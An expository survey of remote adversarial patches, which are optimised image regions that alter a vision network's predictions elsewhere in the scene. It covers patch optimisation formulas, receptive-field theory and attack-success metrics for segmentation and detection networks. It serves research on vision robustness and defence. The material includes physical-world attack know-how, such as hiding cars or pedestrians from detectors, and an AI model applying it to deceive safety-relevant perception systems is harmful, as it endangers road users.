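# Adversarial patches that exploit large receptive fields in vision networks

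## Adversarial patches and what makes one remote

An adversarial patch is a small region of an image whose pixels an attacker has optimised to make a neural network err. The attacker can paste it into a digital image, or print it and put it where a camera will record it. Attackers usually accept that people will notice the patch. Most patches sit on the object that the attacker wants to disguise. A remote patch sits somewhere else and changes the network's prediction for a part of the image that the patch does not cover. For instance, a sticker on a building front might cause the network to label a car further down the street as road.

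This can happen because many vision networks compute the prediction for one place from evidence spread over much of the image. An output's receptive field is the part of the image that can affect it. Designers have enlarged receptive fields because an object's surroundings help identify it. Most direct experiments on remote patches date from 2019 to 2024, and their numerical results apply to models from those years.

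### Networks that label places

Remote patches concern networks that make predictions for specific locations in an image, unlike image classifiers, which give one label to the whole image. Nearly all the research covers two tasks.

Semantic segmentation assigns a class to every pixel. For an image of height H and width W and a set of C classes, the network outputs H × W × C probabilities, and each pixel takes its most probable class. *IPatch* (Mirsky, 2021) describes the common design as an encoder, which turns the image into a grid of learned features, joined to a decoder, which turns those features into a full-size map of labels. Much of the work uses Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes with classes such as road, building, sky, car and person.

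An object detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score. The YOLO family of detectors does this in a single pass. It divides the image into a grid, and each cell predicts several boxes, an "objectness" score for whether a box holds any object, and a probability for each class. Faster R-CNN works in two stages, first proposing regions that may hold an object and then classifying them. Both discard boxes whose score falls below a threshold, so an attacker can hide an object by pushing its score below that threshold.

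### From invisible noise to a visible patch

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a network get it wrong. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2022) traces the original form to work by Szegedy and others. In that form, the alteration is noise too faint for a person to notice. The attacker looks for a perturbation δ, smaller than a small limit ε, that makes the network's output on x + δ differ from its output on the original input x. The noise may change every pixel, which is easy to do in an image file but nearly impossible on a real street.

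In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown, Mané and colleagues dropped the limit on visibility and instead confined the change to one area, replacing the pixels there outright. In their demonstration, a classifier classified a photograph of a banana on a table as "banana" with 97% confidence. After they put a printed sticker on the table, the result changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence.

Although the sticker was beside the banana, its effect was not yet remote in any useful sense, because a classifier has a single output for the whole image. Brown and colleagues thought the sticker determined that output because it was more salient than anything else in view. They therefore expected a toaster patch shown to a detector or segmentation network "not to affect other portions of the image." In *DPatch*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018) tried the toaster patch on Faster R-CNN and found that the detector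 still recognised the other objects. They thought the patch failed because Faster R-CNN classifies roughly 20,000 candidate regions per image, and the patch would have to disrupt a great many of them. They then trained a patch against the detector itself.

### How an attacker optimises a patch

Training a patch resembles training a network, except that the network's weights stay fixed and the patch's pixels change.

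1. Fill the patch with random colours.
2. Paste it into a training image, over whatever was there.
3. Run the network and compute a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is.
4. Work backwards through the network to find the gradient, which gives, for each patch pixel, how much the loss would rise or fall if that pixel's colour changed slightly.
5. Move every pixel a small step in the helpful direction, keep the colours within the valid range, and repeat.

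Lee and Kolter (2019), in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, wrote the last step as

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\big(\delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta J)\big)$$

Here δ is the patch, J is the detector's loss against the correct labels, and α is the step size. They ran this for 300,000 iterations. Lee and Kolter pointed out that the DPatch procedure never clipped its colours, so its patches were not valid images. With clipping added, the patches became much weaker.

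The receptive field matters in step 4. A patch pixel has a gradient only if some chain of operations connects it to the output that the loss measures. Without such a chain, the gradient is exactly zero, and training cannot make the pixel affect that output.

A patch trained on one image may depend on the accidents of that image. For a universal patch, one that also works on unseen images, the attacker averages the loss over many pictures. Brown and colleagues stated the full objective as

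$$\hat p = \arg\max_p\ \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\big[\log \Pr(\hat y \mid A(p,x,l,t))\big]$$

where A pastes patch p into image x at location l after applying a transformation t, and ŷ is the class that the attacker wants. More pictures help, with diminishing returns: Mirsky trained patches on between 1 and 243 images and found that each further gain took an exponentially larger set.

Averaging over t and l addresses a different problem, which is that ordinary adversarial examples tend to fail when the camera moves or the light changes. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) dealt with this by building the variation into the optimisation, a method they named expectation over transformation. At every gradient step, the attacker applies random changes in rotation, scale, position, brightness and so on, and differentiates through them, so the optimisation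 favours patterns that work across the whole range. They used it to make a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labelled "rifle" in 82 of 100 photographs. Lee and Kolter's ranges for a detector patch were modest by comparison: tilts of up to 5 degrees, turns of up to 10, a width of 80 to 120 pixels in a 416-pixel image, brightness between 0.4 and 1.6 times the original, and any position in the frame.

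A patch's effect can depend heavily on its exact position. In *Suppress with a Patch*, Pavlitskaya, Hendl and colleagues (2022) trained a patch to erase all of YOLOv3's detections while it sat at the centre of the image. It removed 95% of them there, but only about 18% when shifted by a single pixel. Patches trained at random positions removed 72% to 73.5%, so they were somewhat weaker but much more tolerant of being moved. (These results were measured against the same image with a plain white patch, so that objects the patch merely hides don't count as successes.) *TAPDreamer* (2026) found the same fragility in a network that controls a robot. Patches optimised separately for each of four positions all cut the robot's task success to zero. But when the upper-left patch was moved unchanged to the other three corners, success was 93.5% to 95%, about the same as with a random pattern. A patch's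 failure after being moved may therefore be weak evidence about whether the network is vulnerable at the new position.

All of this assumes that the attacker can compute gradients, which requires white-box access to the network's architecture and weights. A black-box attacker must instead query the network and learn from its outputs, or train the patch on a substitute network and hope that it transfers. Brown and colleagues tested transfer by training on four classifiers and attacking a fifth. For segmentation, Mirsky's patches succeeded at most 25.3% of the time on networks they were not trained on. Researchers are still working on transfer, and *OmniPatch* (2026) aims to make a universal patch that works on both convolutional and transformer segmentation models. Most published results are white-box and are best read as a worst case for the defender.

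### The definition

Nakka and Salzmann (2019), in *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks*, supplied the notation that makes "remote" exact. Take two masks the size of the image, each holding a 0 or a 1 at every pixel. The perturbation mask M is 1 where the attacker may change pixels. The target mask F (they call it the fooling mask) is 1 where the attacker wants the prediction to change. The attack is indirect when the two do not intersect:

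$$M \odot F = 0$$

with ⊙ meaning pixel-by-pixel multiplication. A remote patch is an attack that meets this condition and whose M is also a small, confined region. Both parts are needed. In Nakka and Salzmann's opening experiment M covered every pixel of the static classes, which Nakka and Salzmann list as road, building, vegetation, sky and several more, while F covered people and vehicles. That is indirect, but nobody would call it a patch.

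Their objective has two parts. Let X be the clean image, f(·)ⱼ the network's prediction at pixel j, yⱼ the label that the network gave that pixel before the attack, yⱼᵗ the label that the attacker wants there, and J the cross-entropy loss, which is small when the network gives the stated label a high probability. The attacker then solves

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_\delta \sum_{j:\,F_j=1} J\big(y^{t}_j, f(X+M\odot\delta)_j\big) + \sum_{j:\,F_j=0} J\big(y_j, f(X+M\odot\delta)_j\big)$$

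The left-hand sum pushes pixels inside F towards the new label, which in these experiments was the nearest background class, such as road for a car. The right-hand sum keeps every other pixel at its old label. If the attacker does not care which wrong label appears, the left-hand sum becomes −J(yⱼ, …), which drives down the original label's probability. The two sums can conflict, because F is often small and the preserved area large. Nakka and Salzmann therefore ignored the loss at pixels that already had the desired label with a confidence of at least 0.3. Pixels outside F kept their labels more than 98% of the time.

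The formula adds noise of limited size inside M. For a visible patch P that replaces part of the scene, the input becomes (1 − M) ⊙ X + M ⊙ P, and the rest of the formula stays the same.

Preserving the other labels makes an attack discreet but does not make it remote. Mirsky's loss excludes everything outside the target region, yet the patches are still remote. *Semantically Stealthy Adversarial Attacks Against Segmentation Models* (2022) aims to change chosen labels and keep the others, but these aims do not restrict where the altered pixels lie.

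The idea has several names. Nakka and Salzmann wrote of "indirect local attacks" in 2019. *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection* (2019) studied contextual patches, which overlap no object of interest and exploit a detector's use of surroundings. Mirsky introduced the term "remote adversarial patch" in 2021 and presented such patches as a new class. Mirsky argued that earlier patches either affected the area around them or, like Lee and Kolter's, suppressed every detection at once, whereas a remote patch could make the network predict a chosen class at a chosen distant location. Mirsky also claimed the first patch against segmentation networks, but that is true only if one excludes Nakka and Salzmann's fixed rectangle of bounded noise, which had already disrupted distant labels.

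### Near relatives and borderline cases

A sticker on the object fails the condition because M lies inside F. The standard example is from *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), in which black and white stickers on a stop sign caused a classifier to mislabel it. Attaching the patch to the target is still the usual physical set-up, which is why *AdvScene* (2026) uses it. Whole-image noise also fails, because M is then 1 everywhere, including inside F.

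A patch beside the object is harder to classify as remote or not. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, designed three printed strips, each 3.2 metres by 20 centimetres, that lie on the ground around a car and hide it from an overhead detector. The driver parks inside the pattern without altering the car. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, compared the same layout with a patch on the roof. If F is the car, the strips satisfy M ⊙ F = 0 and so count as remote, but only barely, because even a network with a fairly small receptive field would take in both strip and car. The condition sets no minimum distance, which a claim about large receptive fields needs. Nakka and Salzmann added one by allowing changes only at pixels at least 50, 100 or 150 pixels away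 from any person or vehicle.

Another kind of patch is a translucent film on the camera's lens. For *The Translucent Patch*, Zolfi, Kravchik and colleagues printed blurry coloured ovals on transparent paper and fixed it to the lens. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) had done something similar against a classifier. The film tints the scene without covering it, so each pixel becomes a blend, original × (1 − α) + colour × α, where α is the film's opacity at that point. Zolfi and colleagues optimised the ovals' positions, sizes, shears and colours to lower the detector's confidence in stop signs and displace their boxes, with penalties for disturbing other classes and for unprintable colours. The printed film stopped YOLOv5 from finding 42.27% of stop signs, while the detector kept nearly 80% of its detections of other classes. The attack is contactless because nobody touches the sign. But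 a sign may appear behind an oval in one frame and behind clear film in the next, and the success rate counts both, so it does not measure remote influence.

Other patches only produce a false detection where they lie, so the region that changes is the patch's own, and M and F coincide. DPatch was meant to make the patch the only object detected. Lee and Kolter found that in practice the detector often detected the patch with high confidence but still detected everything else. They suspected this was because the loss rewarded a box at the patch, which falls in one grid cell, and barely penalised detections of the other objects.

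Whether a patch counts as remote depends on how F is drawn. In one borderline case, a patch lies on the road and touches a car's shadow. Segmentation datasets label shadowed road as road, so if F is drawn around the car, the patch is remote even though its distance from F is almost zero. But the shadow may well be evidence for the car, and covering it with anything could weaken the prediction. Separating the effect of the pattern from that of hiding the shadow requires a plain patch of the same size in the same place, like Pavlitskaya and colleagues' white one.

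Suppose a detector draws a large box around a bicycle, and the patch is inside the box but on the wall behind the frame. The patch is remote if F is the bicycle's own pixels, but not if F is the box. The box is the stricter choice and probably the better one for detectors, since it is what the network predicts and what most detection datasets record. Studies that place patches at random in the image, such as those by Lee and Kolter and by Pavlitskaya and colleagues, will put some of them on objects under either definition. The white-patch comparison corrects for objects that the patch hides, but not for adversarial pixels that lie on an object and attack it directly, so the 73.5% figure mixes direct and remote effects in unknown proportion.

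## Receptive fields and how far a pixel's influence reaches

A remote patch can work only if the network passes information from the patch to the target region. An output's theoretical receptive field contains every input pixel connected to it, and depends only on the network's architecture. Its effective receptive field contains only the pixels that have a non-negligible effect on it, so this field also depends on the weights and the images. In deep convolutional networks, the effective field is usually much smaller than the theoretical one.

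### Calculating the theoretical field

A convolutional layer computes each output value as a weighted sum over a small window of its input. The kernel size k is the number of inputs the window samples in each direction, typically three. The stride s is how far the window moves between outputs, so a stride of 2 halves the width of the map. The dilation d is the spacing between sampled inputs. With d = 1 they are adjacent, and with d = 2 the layer skips every other one. A dilated window spans d(k − 1) + 1 positions without needing extra weights.

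Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derived the width of the field by working backwards from a single output. If that output depends on $r_l$ positions in the map that layer l produces, then in the map that layer l reads it depends on

$$r_{l-1} = s_l\, r_l + (k_l - s_l)$$

positions. Starting from one position at the last layer, and putting d(k − 1) + 1 in place of k where a layer is dilated, gives the width in image pixels:

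$$r_0 = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} d_l\,(k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

The distance in image pixels between neighbouring positions in layer l's input is the product of the strides of all earlier layers. A layer with kernel size k and dilation d widens the receptive field by d(k − 1) times that distance. If a network has several paths from input to output, as residual networks do, its receptive field is as large as that of the widest path, provided the paths' fields are centred on the same place.

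Four 3×3 layers with stride 1 and dilations of 1, 2, 4 and 8 add 2, 4, 8 and 16 pixels to the initial one, so the receptive field is 31 pixels wide. Without dilation, each layer adds 2 pixels and the field is 9 pixels wide. Both stacks have the same number of weights. Yu and Koltun (2015), in *Multi-Scale Context Aggregation by Dilated Convolutions*, proposed this doubling pattern because the field grows exponentially with the number of layers while the number of weights grows only linearly.

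Segmentation networks usually apply dilated layers to a feature map that earlier layers have shrunk. If the map is an eighth of the image's width, each step on it spans 8 image pixels. The same four layers then add 30 × 8 = 240 pixels to the width of each map position's receptive field, compared with 64 pixels without dilation. Even if each position initially covered only its own 8×8 block, the receptive fields would be 248 and 72 pixels wide.

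Yu and Koltun's module used dilations of 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 1, which gives it a receptive field of 67×67 map positions, slightly larger than the 64×64 map it received. For Cityscapes, whose images are 2,048 pixels wide, they added layers with dilations of 32 and 64. By the formula, that module adds 258 × 8 = 2,064 pixels to the receptive field's width. An output in the middle of a street scene is therefore connected to every pixel in it. An output at the left edge is not connected to the right edge, because only half of the field extends to its right.

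Strides also enlarge the receptive field, because they multiply the number of pixels each later layer adds. Araujo and colleagues give the convolutional part of VGG-16, an image classifier that many early segmentation networks adapted, a field of 212 pixels and a total stride of 32. Another 7×7 layer would add 6 × 32 = 192 pixels, for a total of 404. They also report fields of 483 pixels for ResNet-50, 1,027 for ResNet-101 and 3,039 for Inception-ResNet-v2. Classifiers usually take images a few hundred pixels wide, so in the later networks each final feature can depend on the whole image.

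The formula gives the extent of a receptive field but not how densely the network samples it. A single 3×3 layer with dilation 12 spans 25×25 positions but uses only nine of them. When the dilation doubles from one layer to the next, the stacked layers together cover every position in the field.

A pixel outside an output's theoretical receptive field is not used to compute that output, so its gradient is zero whatever the weights, and a patch there has no effect. Some defences rely on this. *PatchGuard* (2020) starts from the observation that ResNet-50's local features have fields of 483×483 pixels, so even a small patch falls inside most of them, whereas smaller fields would limit how many features the patch could corrupt. A pixel inside the field may still have little influence, because the weights connecting it to the output may be tiny.

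### Operations that connect the whole image

Some operations make the theoretical field the entire image in one step, and the formula for local layers no longer applies.

Global pooling averages a feature map over all its positions. *ParseNet* (Liu, Rabinovich and Berg, 2015) attached that average to the features at every location, so each pixel's label depends in part on every other pixel. *Pyramid Scene Parsing Network* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2016) pooled at four scales, dividing the map into 1, 4, 9 and 36 regions, and gave every location the results from all four.

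Attention updates each position with a weighted sum over other positions. If the sum covers the whole feature map, a single layer connects every position to every other. *PatchCURE* (2023) notes that a vision transformer, built from attention layers, can have a global receptive field at every layer. In *New Threats against Object Detector with Non-local Block*, Huang, Wang and colleagues derived the corresponding gradients for an attention layer inserted into a convolutional detector.

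Normalisation can also connect distant pixels. Batch normalisation rescales features by their mean and variance. During training, it computes these statistics from all positions, so the receptive field is the whole image. After training, it uses fixed values and, as Araujo and colleagues point out, leaves the receptive field unchanged. Layers such as instance normalisation still compute their statistics from the current image after training, so their receptive field remains the whole image.

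Post-processing may also extend a pixel's influence. *DeepLab* (Chen, Papandreou and colleagues, 2016) passes its segmentation network's output through a conditional random field, which compares every pair of pixels and favours giving the same label to nearby pixels of similar colour. This technically connects every pixel to every other, but the connection weakens quickly with distance.

Newer models are still designed to have global receptive fields. State-space vision models process an image as a sequence of small tiles. *SF-Mamba* (2026) describes the earlier MambaVision as scanning this sequence in only one direction, so an output can draw on later tiles only through nearby convolutions. SF-Mamba lets information pass in both directions, and its measured receptive field covers the image above and below the output about equally.

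### The effective field

Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured influence by the derivative

$$\frac{\partial y_{0,0}}{\partial x_{i,j}}$$

where $y_{0,0}$ is the output at the centre of the map and $x_{i,j}$ is an input pixel. This is the kind of gradient that an attacker uses to train a patch, but taken for a single output instead of a loss. To find it for all pixels at once, Luo and colleagues set the error signal to 1 at the chosen output and 0 at all others, then propagated it backwards through the network. The result depends on the image, so they averaged over many inputs.

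They found that influence is concentrated near the centre and falls off roughly as a Gaussian. The reason is that central pixels have more routes to the output. Consider the undilated four-layer stack along one dimension, with every weight equal to 1 and nothing nonlinear between the layers. The derivative at each pixel is then simply the number of routes from that pixel to the output. Across the nine pixels of the field, the counts are

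$$1,\ 4,\ 10,\ 16,\ 19,\ 16,\ 10,\ 4,\ 1$$

An edge pixel has only one route, which moves as far as possible in the same direction at every layer. A central pixel has 19, because steps to the left and right can cancel. In two dimensions the counts multiply, giving 361 routes from the centre and one from each corner.

A route through n layers is a sum of n independent steps, and by the central limit theorem such sums approach a Gaussian distribution. With equal weights its standard deviation, which Luo and colleagues took as the approximate radius of the effective field, is

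$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{n\,(k^2-1)}{12}}$$

With n layers of kernels k pixels wide, the theoretical receptive field is n(k − 1) + 1 pixels wide. Its width grows in proportion to n, while the effective field's width grows in proportion to √n, so the effective field's share of the theoretical field shrinks as 1/√n. With 3-pixel kernels, the effective field's standard deviation is 1.6 pixels in a 9-pixel theoretical field after four layers, and 8.2 pixels in a 201-pixel field after a hundred.

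The derivation makes strong assumptions: a single channel, stride 1, and the same weight distribution in every layer. Real weights may be negative, so routes with opposite signs can cancel. Luo and colleagues handled this by assuming random weights with a mean of zero. The expected gradient is then zero everywhere, but its variance spreads through the layers in the same way as the route counts. For ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, they also assumed that which units are switched off is independent of the weights and of the gradients arriving from later layers. These conditions describe an untrained network much better than a trained one. Even when they hold, the theorem describes the overall shape, and the influence of any single pixel can depart from the curve.

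Their experiments on untrained networks agreed fairly well with the theory. On a logarithmic scale, the effective field's size grew with depth at a slope of 0.56, compared with a predicted 0.5. Its share of the theoretical field fell at a slope of −0.43, compared with a predicted −0.5. They counted a pixel as inside the effective field if its influence exceeded about 4.6% of the central pixel's.

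Training widened the effective receptive field of a residual network for street-scene segmentation from about 100 pixels across to almost 150. The network's theoretical field was 505 pixels across, so the trained effective field still covered under a third of the theoretical width and less than a tenth of the theoretical area. The paper does not prove why training has this effect, and the Gaussian argument gives no upper limit on the widening.

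Dilation also enlarges the effective field. When Luo and colleagues replaced three of 15 ordinary layers with layers of dilation 2, 4 and 8, the effective field grew significantly and became rectangular. In the four-layer example with equal weights, a layer with dilation d contributes d² × 2/3 to the variance, so σ is about 7.5 pixels with dilation and 1.6 without. Dilation therefore makes the effective radius 4.6 times as large, while the theoretical field becomes only 3.4 times as wide. The last layer contributes three quarters of the variance, so the sum no longer consists of many similar steps and there is little reason to expect a Gaussian.

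Other measurements also found effective fields well short of the theoretical ones. Liu, Rabinovich and Berg slid a small square of random noise across an image and recorded where it altered a chosen feature in a VGG-based segmentation network. The theoretical field was 404×404 pixels, but the area where the noise had a noticeable effect covered barely a quarter of the image. *Towards Robust Semantic Segmentation against Patch-based Attack via Attention Refinement* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) averaged gradients over 1,000 images for three later segmentation models. The effective field was fairly small in the model built on ConvNeXt, a convolutional network without attention, and moderate in the model built on Swin, a transformer whose attention operates within local windows. It covered almost the whole image in the third model, which was built on a transformer with global attention.

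### Why designers wanted larger fields

Local appearance is often ambiguous. Zhao and colleagues found that a standard convolutional segmentation network had labelled a boat as a car. The boat looked like a car, and only the river around it would have shown otherwise. The network also missed a pillow that matched the bed sheet. Large objects cause a different problem, since they can extend beyond the receptive field and receive inconsistent labels in different parts. Araujo and colleagues note that a detector with a small receptive field may likewise fail to recognise large objects.

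Image classifiers obtain large receptive fields with little computation by repeatedly shrinking the feature map, but segmentation needs a label for every pixel. Removing the later shrinking steps preserves detail but also reduces the receptive field. Dilation restores the field's size, and Chen and colleagues used it to compute features every 8 pixels instead of every 32.

The table shows useful gains in mean intersection over union (mIoU), the overlap between the predicted and correct label maps, averaged over classes and given as a percentage. PASCAL VOC 2012 has 20 object classes and a background class, while ADE20K has 150 object and surface classes.

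| Change to the network | Dataset | mIoU before | mIoU after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilation raised from 4 to 8 in one layer (Chen and colleagues) | VOC 2012 | 59.80 | 63.41 |
| Basic dilated module added (Yu and Koltun) | VOC 2012 | 69.8 | 71.3 |
| Global average added (Liu, Rabinovich and Berg) | VOC 2012 | 65.82 | 69.43 |
| Global average added (Zhao and colleagues) | ADE20K | 37.23 | 40.07 |
| Pooling at four scales added (Zhao and colleagues) | ADE20K | 37.23 | 41.68 |

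Chen and colleagues' comparison is the cleanest test of field size because both versions had a 4×4 kernel and 65.1 million parameters. Changing the dilation widened that layer's field from 128 to 224 pixels. But the benefit depended on how well the networks were trained. In the original DeepLab results, a large-field version scored 2.45 points higher than the small-field one. When Liu, Rabinovich and Berg retrained both with better settings, the two scored 65.82 and 64.96, a gap of less than one point. Their global average gave no benefit until they rescaled the features to make the local and global parts comparable in size. Yu and Koltun's module also did not improve accuracy until they changed how they initialised its weights.

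Pooling raised the accuracy of Zhao and colleagues' residual network by several points, which is also evidence about the effective receptive field. The network's theoretical field was already larger than the input image, so pooling did not connect any previously unconnected pixels, but it gave information from distant pixels a much shorter path to each output.

Huang and colleagues found that adding an attention layer to a detector raised the share of stop signs detected from 78.6% to 80.6%. Araujo and colleagues plotted image classification accuracy against theoretical receptive field size for well-known networks and found a roughly logarithmic relationship, with each further gain in accuracy requiring a much larger field. They suggested that a large field is necessary for high accuracy but far from sufficient, and acknowledged that depth, width and other features also varied across the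 networks.

Wider context also caused some mistakes without any attacker. In one of Liu, Rabinovich and Berg's examples, the global average helped the network tell a spotted dog from a sheep, but also led it to label a spotted horse as a dog.

### When the change is large

An effective receptive field measured on clean images describes the effect of changing a pixel slightly. A patch lets an attacker replace hundreds or thousands of pixels with any colours, so the measured field may understate how far the attacker's influence reaches.

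Part of the problem is that the cut-off for the effective field excludes pixels that still have some influence. Under a Gaussian, a pixel three standard deviations from the centre has about 1% of the central pixel's influence, which puts it outside the effective field by Luo and colleagues' rule. But changing it by 100 brightness levels would have roughly the same effect as changing the central pixel by one level. A 50×50 patch contains 2,500 such pixels, and optimisation can make their effects add up instead of cancelling. *Using LIP to Gloss Over Faces in Single-Stage Face Detection Networks* (2017) reports that a perturbation aimed at one face lies mostly within the effective field of that face's output, but the part in the tails can spill into a neighbouring face's field and disrupt the perturbation meant for the neighbour.

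A second difficulty is that networks are not linear. Suppose a unit outputs max(0, x − 0.5), and x stays below 0.5 in every clean image. The average gradient over those images is zero, yet a patch that raises x to 1 activates the unit. Conversely, a unit that responds strongly to the first small change and then levels off will look more exploitable than it is.

An exact formula connects the two kinds of change. Let x be the clean image, x̂ the patched one and f a feature of the network. Then

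$$f(\hat x) - f(x) = \left[\int_0^1 \nabla f\big(x + \gamma(\hat x - x)\big)\,d\gamma\right]\cdot(\hat x - x)$$

A patch's effect equals the size of the change it makes to the image multiplied by the gradient averaged along the straight path from the clean image to the patched one. In *Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms*, Yu, Chen and colleagues use this formula but approximate the path average with the ordinary effective receptive field. This approximation is the weak step, because images along the path contain a partly faded patch and don't resemble clean images.

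The effective receptive field predicted a patch's influence reasonably well in tests. On ResNet-50, with a measured effective radius of 71 pixels, a patch's influence on the final feature map fell off from the patch's centre in a Gaussian-like curve. The largest change in any feature vector was predicted to be at least 2.2 times the average length of the clean vectors, and this held for 99.2% of test images.

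However, those patches attacked a classifier that averages its final features over the whole image. Such a patch can succeed by producing one very large feature at its own location, and nothing in the optimisation favoured effects further away. The decay that Yu and colleagues measured therefore may not apply to a patch trained to alter a distant pixel's label. They also found that the change at the patch's location, relative to the average clean feature, rose from 1.05 in an early stage of the network to 3.39 in the last. Later layers therefore received inputs far from their normal range, and an average over clean images may be a poor guide to how they respond.

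The way researchers average the gradients matters as well. If a pixel raises an output on half the images and lowers it on the other half, a signed average can show no influence, although an attacker could exploit it on every one of them. *SF-Mamba* squares the gradients, which avoids this. *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (2021) keeps only the positive ones. Yuan and colleagues add up the gradients of all the classes at the central pixel, so a change that raises the score for "road" and lowers the score for "car" by the same amount would disappear from the map, even though it is exactly what an attacker needs. (Their formula refers to class probabilities, which always sum to one and would give a gradient of zero, so the maps presumably use the scores from which the network computes those probabilities.)

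The effective field has been a useful guide to where patches work. Huang and colleagues found that patches affected an ordinary convolutional detector almost only at close range, and among the three models that Yuan and colleagues compared, those with larger effective fields were more vulnerable to a patch in the corner of the image. But a distant patch can still work when the effective field is small. A patch is certain to have no effect on an output only if it lies outside that output's theoretical field, which is impossible when the theoretical field covers the whole image. To find out how far an attacker can reach in such a network, researchers have to optimise patches at increasing distances from the target, and a failed attempt may only mean that the optimisation was too weak.

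## How a remote effect is measured

To show that a patch has a remote effect, researchers need a score for what changed in the target region and a comparison that rules out other causes. The standard accuracy scores for segmentation and detection are poorly suited to this because they average over whole images and many classes.

### Accuracy scores

The basic score for segmentation is intersection over union (IoU), calculated for one class at a time. True positives (TP) are pixels that the network correctly assigns to the class. False positives (FP) are pixels that it wrongly assigns to the class, and false negatives (FN) are pixels of the class that it labels as something else. Then

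$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN}$$

The score is 1 if the predicted and true areas match exactly and 0 if they don't overlap. Mean IoU (mIoU) averages the score over the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one like road. Some researchers pool the pixel counts from all test images before dividing, while others score each image and average the results. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, used both methods to measure how well defences locate patches, and noted that the pooled score is more sensitive to large areas.

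A detector's predicted box counts as correct if it has the right class and its IoU with a real object's box reaches a threshold, often 0.5. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Accepting boxes with lower confidence raises recall but usually lowers precision. Average precision (AP) is the area under one class's precision-recall curve, and mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over classes.

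### Scores for the attack

Nakka and Salzmann calculated their main scores only inside the target region F. If yⱼ is the label of pixel j before the attack, ŷⱼ its label afterwards and yⱼᵗ the label that the attacker wants, the targeted and untargeted success rates are

$$\mathrm{ASR}_t=\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{j:\,F_j=1}\mathbf{1}[\hat y_j=y^t_j]\qquad \mathrm{ASR}_u=\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{j:\,F_j=1}\mathbf{1}[\hat y_j\neq y_j]$$

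where |F| is the number of pixels in the region and **1**[·] is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If the attacker wants a car to become road and the network labels it as a truck, the untargeted rate is 100% and the targeted rate is zero.

Nakka and Salzmann also calculated the mIoU between the clean and attacked predictions inside F. A lower value means a stronger attack. Both comparisons use the network's own clean prediction as the reference, so its existing mistakes don't count as successes for the attacker.

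If mIoU is measured against the attacker's target label map instead, a higher score means a stronger attack. *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection* applied the same idea to a detector. It relabelled every real object as the attacker's chosen class and measured mAP against these false labels. The attack raised mAP from 0 to 18.61%.

"Attack success rate" sometimes refers to the area under the patch rather than the target region. *Adversarial Manhole* (2024), which attacks road scenes, defines it as the share of road pixels under the patch that change label, so a patch could score 100% with no remote effect. The paper's second measure is the affected road area, including errors outside the patch, divided by the patch's area. A value above 1 means that some of the errors lie outside the patch.

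For detectors, the most direct measure is the number of objects per image that the detector misses or invents because of the patch. Researchers can also measure changes in confidence, as Woo and Lee did by averaging the fractional fall in each car's objectness score. This captures a weakened detection even if the car stays above the detection threshold. The choice of score can reverse a conclusion. Woo and Lee trained some patches with simulated weather and concluded that this did not help, because the roof patch's average reduction in objectness fell from 72.59% to 53.76%. But mAP was lower with the weather-trained patches in all three of their layouts, so by that measure those patches would be stronger.

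### A lost pedestrian

Suppose a network perfectly labels a street scene of 2 million pixels containing all 19 Cityscapes classes. Pedestrians fill 80,000 pixels and road fills 800,000. A remote patch then makes the network label one 4,000-pixel pedestrian as road.

The IoU for "person" falls to 76,000 / 80,000 = 0.95. The IoU for "road" falls to 800,000 / 804,000 = 0.995, and the other 17 classes stay at 1. Leaving aside the pixels under the patch, the scores are:

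| Score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| mIoU, whole image | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| Correct pixels, whole image | 100% | 99.8% |
| Targeted success, inside the pedestrian | 0% | 100% |
| mIoU with the clean prediction, inside the pedestrian | 1 | 0 |
| mIoU with the attacker's label map, inside the pedestrian | 0 | 1 |

If this had been the only pedestrian in the image, the IoU for "person" would have been 0 and the whole-image mIoU would have fallen to 0.947. If pixel counts were pooled over hundreds of images, losing this pedestrian would again barely lower the mIoU. Whole-image mIoU therefore depends heavily on how many other pedestrians are in the data.

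A large fall in mean intersection over union (mIoU) also doesn't show where the errors are. In *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, Shekhar, Devkota and colleagues (2025) said they computed mIoU only on pixels outside the patch. This excludes the most obvious local errors but does not separate nearby errors from distant ones. Compared with a random patch, their optimised patches cut mIoU from 0.812 to 0.449 for SegFormer, a transformer, and from 0.684 to 0.299 for BiSeNetV2, a convolutional network. They concluded from example images that the damage stays near the patch in convolutional networks and spreads widely in SegFormer. The examples did not include BiSeNetV2, which had the largest fall in mIoU, so neither the images nor the score shows how far its errors spread.

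### Controls

A control patch has the same size and position as the adversarial one but contains a plain colour or random noise, so any difference between their effects is due to the optimised pattern.

Sometimes a control patch has almost no effect. In *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, the detector's mAP was 76.04% on clean images, between 75.93% and 76.33% with a white, random-noise or out-of-context patch in the corner, and 55.42% with the adversarial patch.

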